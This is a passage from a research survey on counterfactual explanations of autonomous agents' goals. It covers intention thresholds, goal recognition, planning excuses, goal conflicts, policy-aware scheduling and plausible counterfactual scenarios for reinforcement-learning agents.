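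An explanation mentions an intention only if the intention's probability reaches a commitment threshold, which the user sets. With a high threshold, the agent usually does what the explanation says it intends, but much of its behaviour goes unexplained. Lowering the threshold explains more of the behaviour, but more of the explanations turn out wrong. The threshold can also affect answers about switching goals. The agent in that state counts as intending to deliver soup with a threshold of 0.8 but not with 0.9, so "a lower threshold" can answer the question "What would have made it intend to deliver?", even though that answer describes the user's setting rather than the agent.

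Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say that their method cannot give counterfactual answers, because these require a causal model and not just statistics. They leave open which properties a state must have for the agent to commit to a desire, which is the adoption question. One could look for the most similar recorded state in which the intention is above the threshold. But that would show only where the agent tends to go on to deliver soup, not whether the differences between the two states are the reason.

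An intention of this kind can also be low either because the agent isn't trying or because it is trying at something that rarely works. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) proposes to separate the two cases by computing a "potential intention", the highest probability the agent could reach if it chose every action with that desire in mind. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of going on to mop a cell. If its potential intention is 90%, it could mop but generally does something else, so an answer to the adoption question should focus on its priorities. If its potential intention is also 10%, different priorities would not help, because the obstacle is in the environment.

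Montese's larger aim is to explain agents that have several intentions at once. In one example, a self-driving car intends to change lanes and stay safe, and believes it can do both. When another vehicle cuts in, the intentions conflict, so the car brakes, putting safety first. An explanation based on a single goal would miss that the car was still willing to change lanes and might have done so if the other vehicle had not appeared. Montese plans to map which intentions conflict, which help one another and which are independent, but the work is a thesis in progress and reports no results on this yet.

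Goal recognition approaches the problem from the observer's side. A program watches an agent's moves and assigns a probability to each goal the agent might have. Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, explain these conclusions by measuring how strongly the observed moves favour one goal *g* over another *g′*. If both were equally likely at the start, the weight of evidence after the observations O is

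woe(g/g′) = log [ P(g | O) / P(g′ | O) ]

In the paper's example, an agent on a grid heads for one of three cells. Its first moves fit all three equally well. Then it turns right, and the probability of the second cell becomes 0.36 and that of the first 0.27, which gives a weight of 0.28. Three moves later, the weight is 0.85. To answer "Why the second cell?", the program cites the move with the highest weight. To answer "Why not the first?", it cites the right turn, which has the lowest weight. It also uses a planner to show that the agent would have moved up instead if its goal had been the first cell.

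That last answer describes what the observer would have seen if the agent had had another goal. It explains what would have changed the observer's mind but not the agent's, so it doesn't answer an adoption question, although it resembles an answer to one. Forcing the agent to move up would make the program rate the first cell as the more likely goal without giving the agent any reason to go there.

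The explanations help people recognise goals in at least some tasks. Alshehri and colleagues showed 65 people clips from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, and those who received explanations predicted the player's goal better than those who did not (p = 0.03). In a larger study, 280 people judged where ships were heading and whether to send the coast guard. Those who were told what the agent would have done with another goal judged destinations better than those who saw the program's predictions without explanations (p < 0.001), but not clearly better than those who had no help from the program (p = 0.1). Explanations made no difference to decisions about the coast guard, and they made people slower.

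To explain what would make an agent keep or switch its goal, we have to infer what produced the goal as well as the goal itself. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences among six kinds of place and believes some places to be closed. A neural network estimates these preferences and beliefs from the pedestrian's earlier walks, and a second stage predicts the destination from the estimates and the current path. An experimenter can then edit an estimate and rerun the second stage. Replacing a pedestrian's estimated preferences with preferences for another kind of activity shifted the predicted destinations towards places suited to that activity. Marking a place as closed made it a less likely destination, though the paper describes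 this effect as complex.

The second stage still receives the path walked so far, which the pedestrian chose to reach her original destination. This works for questions about a change of mind halfway, such as "What if she now learned that the café was closed?" It works less well for "What if she had known from the start?", because she would probably have taken another path.

The network learned from simulations in which the true preferences and beliefs were known, but no such labels exist for real pedestrians. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires. Someone who walks past a café may think it is closed or may not want coffee. Telling her that it was open would have been enough to make her go in if she thought it was closed, but would have changed nothing if she didn't want coffee. We can't tell from the record of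 her walk which explanation is right, but an experimenter who could tell her that the café was open and watch what she did next might be able to.

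## Changing the situation, the available actions or the goals in a planning problem

The designers of a planning agent have to write down what is true at the start, what each action does and what the agent should achieve, so researchers can change any part of this description and run the planner again. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026) surveys research that does this. It defines a planning problem as ⟨F, A, I, G⟩, where F contains the facts that can be true or false, A the actions, I the facts true at the start and G the facts that must be true at the end.

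Each action has a cost, conditions that determine when the agent can take it, and effects. The effects are the facts it makes true, ADD(a), and the facts it makes false, DEL(a). Taking action a in state s leads to the state

γ(s, a) = (s \ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a)

For example, loading a package at B removes "the package is at B" and adds "the package is in the truck". A plan has to lead from I to a state that contains all of G.

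### What each part can explain

The survey's running example is a truck that has to deliver two packages over a network of roads.

| Part changed | Change in the truck example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | There is a second truck | Each truck can take one package, which costs less |
| Actions | A new road runs from location B or C straight to F | Delivery costs less |
| Initial state | The truck is at an isolated place, X, and a road now connects X to the network | Cheaper plans become available |
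| Goals | After using more fuel than expected, the truck delivers only one package, or unloads both at D | The truck can finish with the fuel it has |

A change in the first three parts can help answer an adoption question because it may make another goal possible or easy enough to pursue. Changing the goals directly cannot help, since the new goal is what needs explaining. In the last row, the explanation is the unexpected fuel use.

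When the question is why an agent kept its goal, the change can also make the goal harder to achieve. Some of the surveyed research alters the actions until no plan can achieve the goal. An agent that drops impossible goals would have dropped its goal under those changes.

Pozanco and colleagues found very few systems that combine even two of these kinds of change, and no systematic way of comparing them. If either a new road or a fuller tank would have let the truck deliver both packages, most current methods would consider only one of these changes.

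### Excuses for an unreachable goal

*Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) starts from a planning problem that has no solution and looks for an "excuse", a small change to the initial state that would make the problem solvable. In the paper's example, a robot in room 0 has the goal of being in room 1. Door 1 leads there, but it is locked and its key is in room 2. Door 2 leads to room 2, but it is also locked and its key is in room 1.

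An excuse may add objects, such as a spare key, but not remove them. It also may not change a fact that could itself make the goal true. Otherwise the robot could reply that it would have reached room 1 if it had already been there.

Many excuses usually remain, and Göbelbecker and colleagues narrow them down in three steps. An excuse is acceptable if no part of the change would have been enough alone. Moving both keys into room 0 fails this test, because either key would do. An acceptable excuse is good if no better one accounts for it. "If door 1 had been unlocked" is not good, because the robot could have unlocked the door itself if the key had been in room 0. Good excuses therefore tend to involve facts that the robot's own actions can't change. Sometimes two excuses account for each other, and both then count as good. With key 2 the robot could unlock door 2, and with door 2 unlocked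 it could fetch key 1, enter room 1 and pick up key 2. The perfect excuses are the good ones with the lowest penalty, based on values the designer sets for each kind of change.

An ordinary planner can do the search once the program has rewritten the problem:

1. The program works out which facts matter for the goal and which of these the robot either cannot change or can change only in a circle.
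2. For each such fact, it adds an artificial action that changes the fact. The planner can use these actions only before the first real one, and they cost so much that the planner won't make extra changes just to shorten the plan.
3. It runs the planner. The artificial actions at the start of the resulting plan are the excuse.
4. If the excuse includes something the robot could have brought about itself, the program makes that the new goal and repeats the search until it finds nothing new.

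Finding an excuse is as hard as planning if the number of new objects is limited. For ordinary propositional planning, the problem is therefore PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In a richer planning language without this limit, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an excuse exists.

To measure running times, Göbelbecker and colleagues took problems from three standard planning domains and made them unsolvable by deleting facts or objects, in up to four rounds. A fast planner that doesn't guarantee the lowest-cost excuse took a few seconds on most problems, though it was much slower in one domain. An optimal planner, which does guarantee it, solved fewer problems within the 30-minute limit. On one delivery problem, the fast planner found an excuse with a cost of 5.5 in about a second, while the optimal planner took 29 minutes to find one with a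 cost of 4.5. On a ring of 12 rooms with locked doors, the fast planner's excuse had twice the lowest possible cost. The experiments involved no users, so they don't show whether people find good excuses more helpful than merely acceptable ones.

### Changing the actions or the agent's knowledge

An excuse changes the description from which the robot plans, but that description may be wrong. If door 1 was unlocked and the robot believed it was locked, someone only had to tell it. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) separates what is true, which stands for what the user knows, from what the agent believes. The method takes these two sets of statements, the rules for actions, and a sequence of actions with its outcome. It returns a different sequence, a correction to the agent's beliefs, or both.

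The simplest case does not involve beliefs. If a sequence of actions δ leads to outcome φ, a counterfactual explanation is a sequence δ′ that the agent can carry out, that leads to ¬φ, and that is as close as possible to δ. Suppose a robot picks up a sturdy object and drops it, and the object doesn't break. Quenching the object (cooling it rapidly) would make it fragile, so the explanation is "pick up, quench, drop", which would break it.

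Belle proposes minimising two measures of closeness together: the difference in the number of actions, and the difference in the number of changeable properties, such as being held or being fragile, that the actions involve. Both compare only totals, which can give odd results. Suppose the robot picks up a glass, drops it, picks it up again and repairs it. (Belle's version leaves out the second pick-up, but under Belle's rules the robot can repair only what it is holding.) Leaving out the repair is the obvious way to end with a broken glass, but it changes the number of actions from four to three. "Pick up, quench, drop, pick up" also leaves the glass broken and has four actions, so it is closer by the first measure. The second measure favours leaving out the repair, and Belle gives no rule for weighing the two. Counting the actions added or removed would favour leaving out the repair, which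 takes one such edit, while the other sequence takes two.

Beliefs matter when the agent has to know that it has succeeded. Suppose the robot has to break an object and know that it is broken. It drops a glass object but can't tell that it broke, because it doesn't know the object is glass. Checking the material before the drop would have solved the problem, as would being told by a user that the object was glass. Some explanations need both an action and a fact. If quenching works only on metal and the robot doesn't know that the sturdy object is metal, the explanation must supply that fact and add the quenching action. If the robot wrongly believes that the object is not metal, the explanation must also remove that belief.

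Belle's account assumes that the agent is right about how actions work, so it does not cover misunderstandings about them. Belle suggests that existing planners for reasoning about knowledge could be adapted to compute the explanations, but reports no implementation, running times or tests with people.

### Planning again with the user's alternative

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) let the user propose the alternative. They first showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and 151 fitted one of seven contrastive types. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out. All seven types concern which actions a plan contains and when they happen, so the study gives little evidence of how often people would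 question the goal itself.

The method has four steps, which the user can repeat:

1. The user asks a question, such as "Why does Jerry drive from shelf 4 to shelf 5?" Jerry is one of two warehouse robots that have to store two pallets.
2. The program turns the alternative into a constraint φ. In this case, the plan must not contain that drive.
3. It adds the constraint to the planning model Π, which gives a restricted model Π × φ.
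4. It runs the same planner on the restricted model and shows the new plan beside the old one.

The original warehouse plan takes 20.003 units of time, the shortest possible, so no plan that avoids the drive can be quicker. If the user still prefers the alternative, they can keep it and add more constraints.

Every plan for the restricted model is also a plan for the original one, so the method can only narrow the choice of plans. It can't show what a third robot or a new route would have made possible. It also keeps the original goal, so it can show whether Jerry could have stored the pallets and done another job too, but not what would have made Jerry do the other job instead.

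Each question requires another run of the planner, on a problem that may be harder than the first. Planning with numerical quantities is undecidable in general, and any planner has limited time and memory. So if the planner finds no plan, the user can't conclude that the alternative was impossible.

### Which goals have to be given up

A single alternative plan may differ from the original in ways unrelated to the question. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, instead identify what all the alternatives have in common. They study oversubscription planning, in which an agent has more goals than its budget allows. Their method takes the planning problem, the budget and the list of optional goals, and finds every minimal conflict, which is a set of goals that the agent cannot achieve together, although it could achieve the rest if it dropped any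 one.

In one example, a truck with 13 units of fuel has three packages to deliver, and a second truck has no fuel. The first truck can deliver any two packages but not all three, so the three deliveries form the only minimal conflict. If someone asks "Why don't you deliver package 0?", the answer is "Because then I would have to give up package 1 or package 2." In general, if two sets of goals, A and B, together make up a minimal conflict, every plan that achieves all of A misses at least one goal in B.

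Such answers are easy to get wrong by hand. In a problem about a lift with passengers 0 to 3, the minimal conflicts are {0, 1, 3}, {0, 2}, {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so taking passenger 2 means taking nobody else. The paper gives this answer for passenger 3, saying that nobody else can be taken, but the lift could take passengers 0 and 3 together.

The program finds the conflicts by starting with all the goals and removing them one at a time, or by starting with none and adding them. At each step, it runs a planner to check whether the agent can achieve all the goals in the current set. It does not have to test every set, because dropping a goal can resolve a conflict but never create one. (The system in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), which puts such conflicts into words for users, includes this rule in a language model's prompt.) In the worst case, the number of planner runs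 still grows exponentially with the number of goals.

Eifler and colleagues tested the search on 1,517 benchmark problems, with 30 minutes for each. When the budget was a quarter of the lowest known cost of achieving every goal, their best version found all the conflicts in 1,026 problems. It did so in 714 problems when the budget was half that cost, and in 580 when it was three quarters. The later algorithms in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) "vastly outperform" these. The list of conflicts is often short, but one problem had 3,060, so it helps to report only those relevant to the user's question.

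Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, ran the first test with people, with only six planning researchers. Each had ten attempts to find a plan worth as many points as possible, out of 14. The three who could ask about conflicts all reached 9 points, after 6.3 attempts on average. The other three averaged 7.3 points, though one gave up early.

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues then ran a larger study, reported in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, with 100 online participants in each of three domains. Half the participants could ask questions, and they found better plans on average in all three domains. Their advantage was significant throughout in a task about organising a family's afternoon and from 15 minutes onwards in a delivery task. It was not significant in a Mars rover task, which had 102 conflicts, compared with 25 and 37 in the other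 two. The researchers excluded people who could ask questions but never did, so those who remained may have been more diligent than the comparison group, which could account for part of the advantage.

### Achievable but not chosen

In that study, when a participant asked why a plan did not satisfy some goal, the tool replied "Actually yes, we can" if the goal was compatible with everything the participant had insisted on. The reply is true and useful, but it shows only that the agent could have achieved the goal. It doesn't explain why the agent left the goal out or what would have made the agent include it.

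Excuses have the same limit. An excuse removes the obstacle that made a goal impossible, but an agent with several goals may still prefer the others. To predict its choice, we also need to know how it values them. Suppose it picks the achievable set of goals with the highest total value. Let V⁺(g) be the value of the best achievable set that contains goal g, and V⁻(g) the value of the best one that doesn't. The agent is certain to pursue g only if

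V⁺(g) > V⁻(g)

Suppose the truck has 13 units of fuel, and packages 0, 1 and 2 are worth 3, 2 and 1. It delivers packages 0 and 1, for a total of 5. It could deliver package 2, but the best set that includes it, packages 0 and 2, is worth 4, which is 1 less. Similarly, one goal can score lower than another when an agent scores its goals separately.

The truck would have delivered package 2 if it had had 16 units of fuel, which is enough to deliver all three packages. It would also have delivered package 2 if that package had been worth more than 2, or if package 1 had been worth less than 1, but in either case it would have left package 1 behind. Someone who wants both packages delivered should therefore ask for more fuel, not a higher value for package 2. The conflict between the three deliveries doesn't depend on their values, so an explanation that gave only the conflict could not have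 distinguished these cases. Eifler and colleagues leave values out because their users often can't say in advance how much each goal matters to them.

An agent that invents a new goal also needs a rule for choosing it. Pozanco and colleagues describe their earlier method, which weighs how far the new goal is from the original one, how well it fits the actions already taken, and how much it would cost to achieve. A truck low on fuel might use this rule and decide to unload both packages at D. An explanation could cite both the low fuel and the weights, since a truck that gave more weight to staying close to its original goal might have delivered one package properly instead.

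### When a policy forbids the alternative

An agent can also have alternatives that are possible but break a policy. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) explains the decisions of an agent that schedules hospital nurses under 20 policies. Some limits are absolute. For example, no nurse can work two different shifts on the same day. Breaking a policy only adds a penalty, and the agent looks for the schedule with the lowest total penalty. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3 points, and understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus 1 for each missing nurse.

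The agent can therefore break even a strict prohibition. It is not permitted to understaff a shift, but the penalty for leaving one shift two nurses short is 7 points, while the penalty for ignoring three preferences is 9. If those were the only options, the agent would understaff the shift.

The program explains a decision by forbidding it, solving the problem again and reporting which policies the new schedule breaks. For example, one nurse, Zelda, has Saturday 3 February off. If the program forbids this, the best schedule has a penalty of 3 points because it goes against Zelda's preference for her days off to start on a Saturday. The user learns that she was given that Saturday off because of this preference.

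A second question is why another nurse, Howard, is not on the day shift on 8 February. To answer it, the solver has to search many combinations of preferences, so the program stops it after five seconds and uses the last schedule found. In that schedule, a nurse called Yanni has to work at night although she prefers days. The program then outputs that "all possible schedules would violate policies", but the search didn't finish, so there may be a schedule that gives Howard the day shift without violating any policy.

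Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. For each explanation, nine said it made sense at first reading. Five wanted more information about Howard's case, and three wanted more about Zelda's.

Neither explanation fully answers an adoption question. Without Zelda's preference for Saturdays, schedules in which she worked on 3 February would no longer have carried a penalty. The schedule the agent chose would not have carried one either, so the agent could have picked either kind. To ensure that she worked that Saturday, a change would have to add a penalty for giving her the day off. For example, if she had preferred her days off to start on a Monday, the agent would have had a reason to schedule her for the Saturday, provided that the other nurses' shifts allowed it.

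## Keeping the hypothetical scenario plausible

The smallest change that flips an agent's decision can produce a situation that could never arise. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Seaquest, a video game in which an agent steers a submarine. The paper's program looks for a minimal change to the screen that would make the agent act differently. For one screen, it drew two submarines, although no screen in its training data had more than one.

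Other scenarios are possible but don't help the person who asked. Gajcin and Dusparic warn that advice wastes people's time and erodes their trust if it is unrealistic or doesn't produce the promised decision.

### Five requirements

Researchers use "plausible" in several senses. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) uses it to mean that the scenario is a possible state of being, and adds that there is no agreed way to produce such scenarios or even to measure how plausible they are. *CF-OPT* (2024) also finds no settled definition in the literature. It is useful to distinguish at least five requirements, illustrated here with the cleaning robot.

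| Requirement | A scenario that fails it |
|---|---|
| It fits the world's rules | The robot is in two cells at once |
| It is reachable through possible events | The broken mop works again, but nobody has repaired or replaced it |
| It is reasonably likely | Between two jobs, a passer-by happens to charge the robot, empty it and repair the mop |
| Its consequences are carried through | The robot rests instead of mopping, but its battery still falls by 40 |
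| The asker could bring it about | The robot has a battery that nobody makes |

A scenario can meet one requirement and fail another. A program that accepts only situations from past records, for instance, will reject some that are possible but have not come up yet. The last requirement matters only to someone who wants to act on the answer. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of smart homes, includes a scene in which none of the relevant conditions could be changed. The counterfactual explanation for that scene differed from an ordinary causal one only in wording.

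*Longitudinal Counterfactuals* proposes judging a change by data that follow the same cases over time. The cleaning robot's log is a small example. In each of the two mopping jobs it records, the robot used 40 units of battery and added 20 units of cargo. A scenario in which mopping used only 5 units of battery would not fit either record.

### Trading distance against implausibility

The search for an answer to an adoption question can include plausibility as a second cost:

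minimise d(x, x′) + λ · I(x′), subject to β(x′, g) = g\*

Here x is the actual situation, x′ is the hypothetical one, d is the size of the change and I is the implausibility of the result. The number λ sets how much extra change we accept for a more plausible scenario. The condition on the right uses Cox's function β and requires the agent to switch from its goal g to the named goal g\*. This condition is separate from d and I because a scenario that doesn't make the agent switch doesn't answer the question, however plausible it is.

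In the delivery robot example, the smallest change that would have made the robot recharge was about 0.168, and it lowered both the parcel's urgency and the battery. Lowering the battery alone took a change of 0.2. Suppose the customer fixes the urgency when ordering, so we give an implausibility of 1 to scenarios that alter it and 0 to the rest. We then select the battery-only scenario whenever λ is above about 0.032. Someone has to choose λ, and that choice can determine which explanation the owner gets.

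Some methods look for the closest scenario within a set of plausible ones instead of penalizing implausible ones (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*). The set may cover regions where recorded situations are common, or include only the recorded situations themselves. Without such a limit, the closest scenario may resemble an adversarial example, in which a change too slight for a person to notice alters a program's output.

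### One event behind three impediments

In Jasinski's case study, the cleaning robot swept cell (3,4) in cycle 2. It would have mopped (3,2) instead only if its battery, cargo and mop had all been different. All three problems arose in cycle 1, when the robot mopped (2,2).

It is more natural to suppose that (2,2) had been clean from the start. The robot would then have mopped (3,2) in cycle 1, because that was its next preference and its battery of 75, cargo of 65 and working mop allowed it. This scenario needs one change instead of three, and the rest follows from the robot's own rules.

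It answers the question "What would have made you mop (3,2) before sweeping (3,4)?" but not "What would have made you mop (3,2) in cycle 2?" Mopping (3,2) would have left the robot with a battery of 35 and a cargo of 85, the same as mopping (2,2) did. Those levels still allow sweeping, and no wet cells would have remained, so the robot would have been sweeping (3,4) in cycle 2, as it was in reality.

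For the robot to mop in cycle 2, (2,2) has to be clean from the start and the spill in (3,2) has to happen only at the end of cycle 1. The robot then sweeps (3,4) first, which in the log uses 30 units of battery and adds 10 units of cargo. It starts cycle 2 with a battery of 45, a cargo of 75 and a working mop, so it mops (3,2). These two changes to the past are still a smaller departure from what happened than three unexplained edits, but finding them requires working through each cycle up to the one in the question.

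### Changing the present or the past

Philosophers have long debated what a counterfactual should change. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) considers a deterministic world, where the laws of nature and the background conditions together fix everything that happens. To imagine that something had been different in such a world, we have to change either the laws or the background conditions. Most philosophers follow David Lewis in keeping the background conditions and allowing "small miracles", which break the laws locally. A backtracking counterfactual keeps the laws and changes the background conditions.

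In a structural causal model, the small miracle is an intervention, which overrides one variable's function and leaves everything upstream unchanged. Backtracking keeps every function and instead changes the values that come from outside the model. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) draws the new outside values from a probability distribution that controls how closely they resemble the old ones. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) argues that backtracking scenarios respect the causal relations between variables.

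For the cleaning robot's battery, one such function is

battery₂ = battery₁ − 40 · mopped₁ − 30 · swept₁

where mopped₁ and swept₁ are 1 if the robot did that job in cycle 1 and 0 if it didn't. An intervention sets battery₂ to 40, which leaves a robot that has just mopped a cell but used only 35 units. Backtracking changes which cells were dirty and lets the function produce 45.

Interventions and backtracking suit different questions. An owner who asks "Would you mop if I charged you, emptied you and repaired your mop now?" is describing an intervention, because nothing the owner does will change the past. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* recommends backtracking for questions about how the past would have had to differ for the present to be different. "What would have made you mop?" is usually such a question. The two approaches can also be combined. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025)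 defines causes in a way that can allow backtracking or rule it out.

Backtracking has no natural stopping point. Cell (2,2) was wet because somebody spilled something, and that person was there for some reason too. One possible rule comes from Ex-Plan, which searches a log for the last event that made a plan's condition fail. For the robot, this rule would stop at cycle 1 for all three impediments. Another comes from the psychology research that Kuhl and colleagues review, in which people who imagine a different past tend to undo events that were recent, exceptional or under someone's control. By that standard, a spill an hour ago is a better place to stop than the day the owner bought the robot.

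### Drawing a situation the agent could have seen

The cleaning robot's beliefs fit on a short list, but an agent that plays a video game from the screen receives thousands of pixels. Changing a few at random rarely gives a picture that the game could produce. Olson and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to draw the changed screen:

1. An encoder compresses the screen into a description that is meant to give no clue to what the agent will do.
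2. A generator learns to redraw the screen from this description and the agent's probabilities for each action. It has to use the probabilities to draw whatever affects the agent's choice.
3. To answer a question, the program starts from the agent's internal representation of the screen and looks for the nearest point at which another action becomes the most likely.
4. The generator redraws the screen with the action probabilities from that point.

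Thirty people rated how real the pictures looked on a scale from 1 to 6. Real screens from the game Space Invaders averaged 4.97, the generated ones 4.00, and those from a simplified version of the program 1.93.

In a second study, 60 people tried to tell a normal Space Invaders agent from one that could not see its own ship. Of the half who were shown generated screens as explanations, 57% identified the flawed agent from videos alone and 90% did so after seeing the screens. The other half were shown real screens, each the closest one, out of 25 million recorded, in which the agent acted differently. Their success rate fell from 63% to 47%, though this drop was not statistically significant. The closest real screen often differed greatly from the screen being explained, for example because the game had restarted. Even an entirely realistic scenario can therefore explain little if too much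 else in it has changed.

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) then fed the generated screens back to five agents to check whether the screens changed the agents' decisions. The agents chose the intended action only 17% to 28% of the time, so most of the screens were not counterfactual explanations. Huber and colleagues suggest that people could still spot the flawed agent because the program never moved the ship that the agent couldn't see. That clue helps people find a blind spot, but it would not help someone who wanted to know what would change an agent's goal.

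Their own method sorts screens by the action the agent takes in them, then translates screens from one action to another, much like turning a picture of a horse into one of a zebra. One network turns a "left" screen into a "right" screen, while another estimates whether the result is real and which action it belongs to. Translating the screen back has to restore the original, which discourages needless changes. The translated screens changed the agent's decision 46% to 70% of the time.

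Huber and colleagues' user study is more relevant to questions about goals. Three Pac-Man agents had each learned from a different reward: for eating blue ghosts, eating power pills or staying alive. The 81 participants included in the analysis had to identify what mattered most to each agent. Out of three points, they averaged 0.80 without explanations, 1.18 with Olson's method and 1.65 with the new one. Compared with having no explanation, neither method made participants better at choosing the right agent for a task or more satisfied, and some complained about visual flaws.

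*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts only five methods that explain a decision by showing a changed state. One picture it reproduces is meant to show when a Ms Pac-Man agent would go left instead of right, but Ms Pac-Man is missing from the picture.

### Scenarios the agent can reach

Two screens can look alike and be many moves apart. If a wall separates two neighbouring cells, a robot may need a long detour to get from one to the other. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search over sequences of actions instead of pictures. Starting from the actual state, their program builds a tree of what the agent could do next and gives each sequence three costs:

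- Reachability is the number of actions in the sequence.
- Fidelity is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose those actions itself. If an agent prefers blue keys, a scenario in which it fetches a red one misrepresents it.
- Stochastic certainty is 1 minus the probability that the agent will choose the wanted action once the sequence is over. The world may change in the meantime, for example because a felled tree grows back.

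The program discards states that don't change the decision and returns the remaining state with the lowest weighted total. Gajcin and Dusparic compared the program with GANterfactual-RL in a grid world, where an agent has to shoot a dragon, and on a frozen lake, where moves can fail.

| Share of cases | Grid world, GANterfactual-RL | Grid world, RACCER | Frozen lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen lake, RACCER |
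|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that got an answer | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Answers that obeyed the game's rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers that flipped the action | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |

RACCER gets perfect scores because it visits only states that the game allows and keeps only those that change the agent's action. This leaves some questions unanswered. In the grid world, 80 of the 123 unanswered questions were about actions that a well-trained agent would never take in that situation, so the right reply is arguably that the agent would not have taken them.

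In a study with 121 participants, those who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the agent's actions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw GANterfactual-RL's (p = 0.0185). They were no better at choosing between two agents, one that prioritized limiting costs and one that prioritized speed.

RACCER explains what could still make an agent do something, rather than what would have made it do so. The cleaning robot's log contains an example. After cycle 2, the robot recharged, emptied its container, rested until a spare mop arrived, and then replaced the broken one. It mopped (3,2) in cycle 7. In cycle 2, the robot could have told its owner that it would get to the cell after these steps if a spare arrived. That is probably more useful than hearing about an old spill, unless the owner wants to know why the cell was still wet.

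### Replaying traffic

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to the past. Its method, CEMA, explains why a self-driving car took a particular action. It rolls a traffic simulation back to a moment before the action, runs it forward 100 times with other drivers behaving differently, and records the runs in which the car repeats the action. The features that best predict the action across these runs are its likely causes.

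In one scene, another car cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows down, so the self-driving car changes lanes. CEMA explains that changing lanes shortens the journey because the other car is slower. If asked what would have happened if the other car had not changed lanes, CEMA answers that the self-driving car would have gone straight on.

How far to roll back depends on the question. To find the purpose of the lane change, CEMA starts just before it and compares the outcomes of runs with and without it. To find what led to the lane change, CEMA starts from the beginning of the car's previous action, so that the other driver's earlier behaviour can vary too. For the cleaning robot, runs that start just before cycle 2 would all include the three impediments, while runs that start before cycle 1 would show where the impediments came from.

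Every run starts from a real moment and follows the simulator's rules, so its scenarios could arise from that moment and their consequences are worked out, to the extent that the simulator is accurate. But the scenarios may involve large changes, or changes a passenger can't make, such as another driver speeding up. The car's destination also stays the same in all of them, so the method as it stands can't explain what would make the car adopt a different one.

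The causes CEMA identified agreed with experts' explanations in four scenes, and it still found the main causes when one scene had 20 vehicles. In a survey, 200 people rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as the best of those written by 54 other people. Their trust in self-driving cars was slightly higher after reading the explanations, but they had also read human-written ones, so the increase can't be attributed to CEMA alone.

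### Working backwards from the wanted action

More recent work uses world models, which are networks that learn to predict an environment's next state from its current state and an action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds a second network, trained on the same experience in reverse order, that predicts the previous state from an action and the state that followed. If a user names the action they wanted, the reversed network can generate the situation in which the agent would normally have taken it.

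Seventy people watched an agent fail at making coffee in a simple game because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. They had to work out what had changed, and had a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly. Those who also saw what the agent had expected were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. The gap was widest when an essential object had been moved (86% against 33%). When the missing object was not essential to the recipe, only 27% of those who saw what the agent had expected were right.

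These effects are large, but the researchers deliberately trained the agents in a world that never changed, so any alteration confused them. The reversed model is based on the same experience, so it is less reliable for situations unlike those in training. The results also don't show how often the agent would take the desired action in the pictured situation, and most of Olson's pictures failed that test.

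*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the search for alternative action sequences to agents whose actions are quantities, such as doses, instead of choices from a list. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have applied counterfactual explanations of learned agents only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

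### The same luck or new luck

If chance affects what happens, changing one thing about the past leaves open whether the luck stays the same. Suppose the next state depends on the current state s, the agent's action a and a chance disturbance ε:

s′ = f(s, a, ε)

We can keep the noise fixed by working out ε from what really happened and then computing f(s, a\*, ε) for another action a\*. Or we can draw fresh samples of ε and see what usually follows from a\*.

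The cleaning robot's mop broke while the robot was mopping (2,2). Would it also have broken if the robot had mopped (3,2) first? If we keep the noise fixed, a worn-out mop would still have broken, but a mop that broke on something sharp in (2,2) would not have. The log doesn't record the cause, so we would have to assume one. If we draw fresh samples instead, we only need to estimate how often mops break, but the answer will describe a typical day rather than the day in question.

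*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that two simulated futures can both look realistic and still differ in hidden background factors. We then can't tell whether the agent's decision or its luck changed the outcome. *Look Back* (2026) tries two ways of holding luck constant. One trains a model on pairs of histories with the same chance events, and the other adapts an existing world model to edit the recorded history instead of generating a new one.

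*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that no amount of ordinary experience is enough to answer such questions. Each record shows one action under one disturbance and never shows what another action would have done under the same disturbance. The paper proposes a correction for cases where the action and the disturbance act as separate forces:

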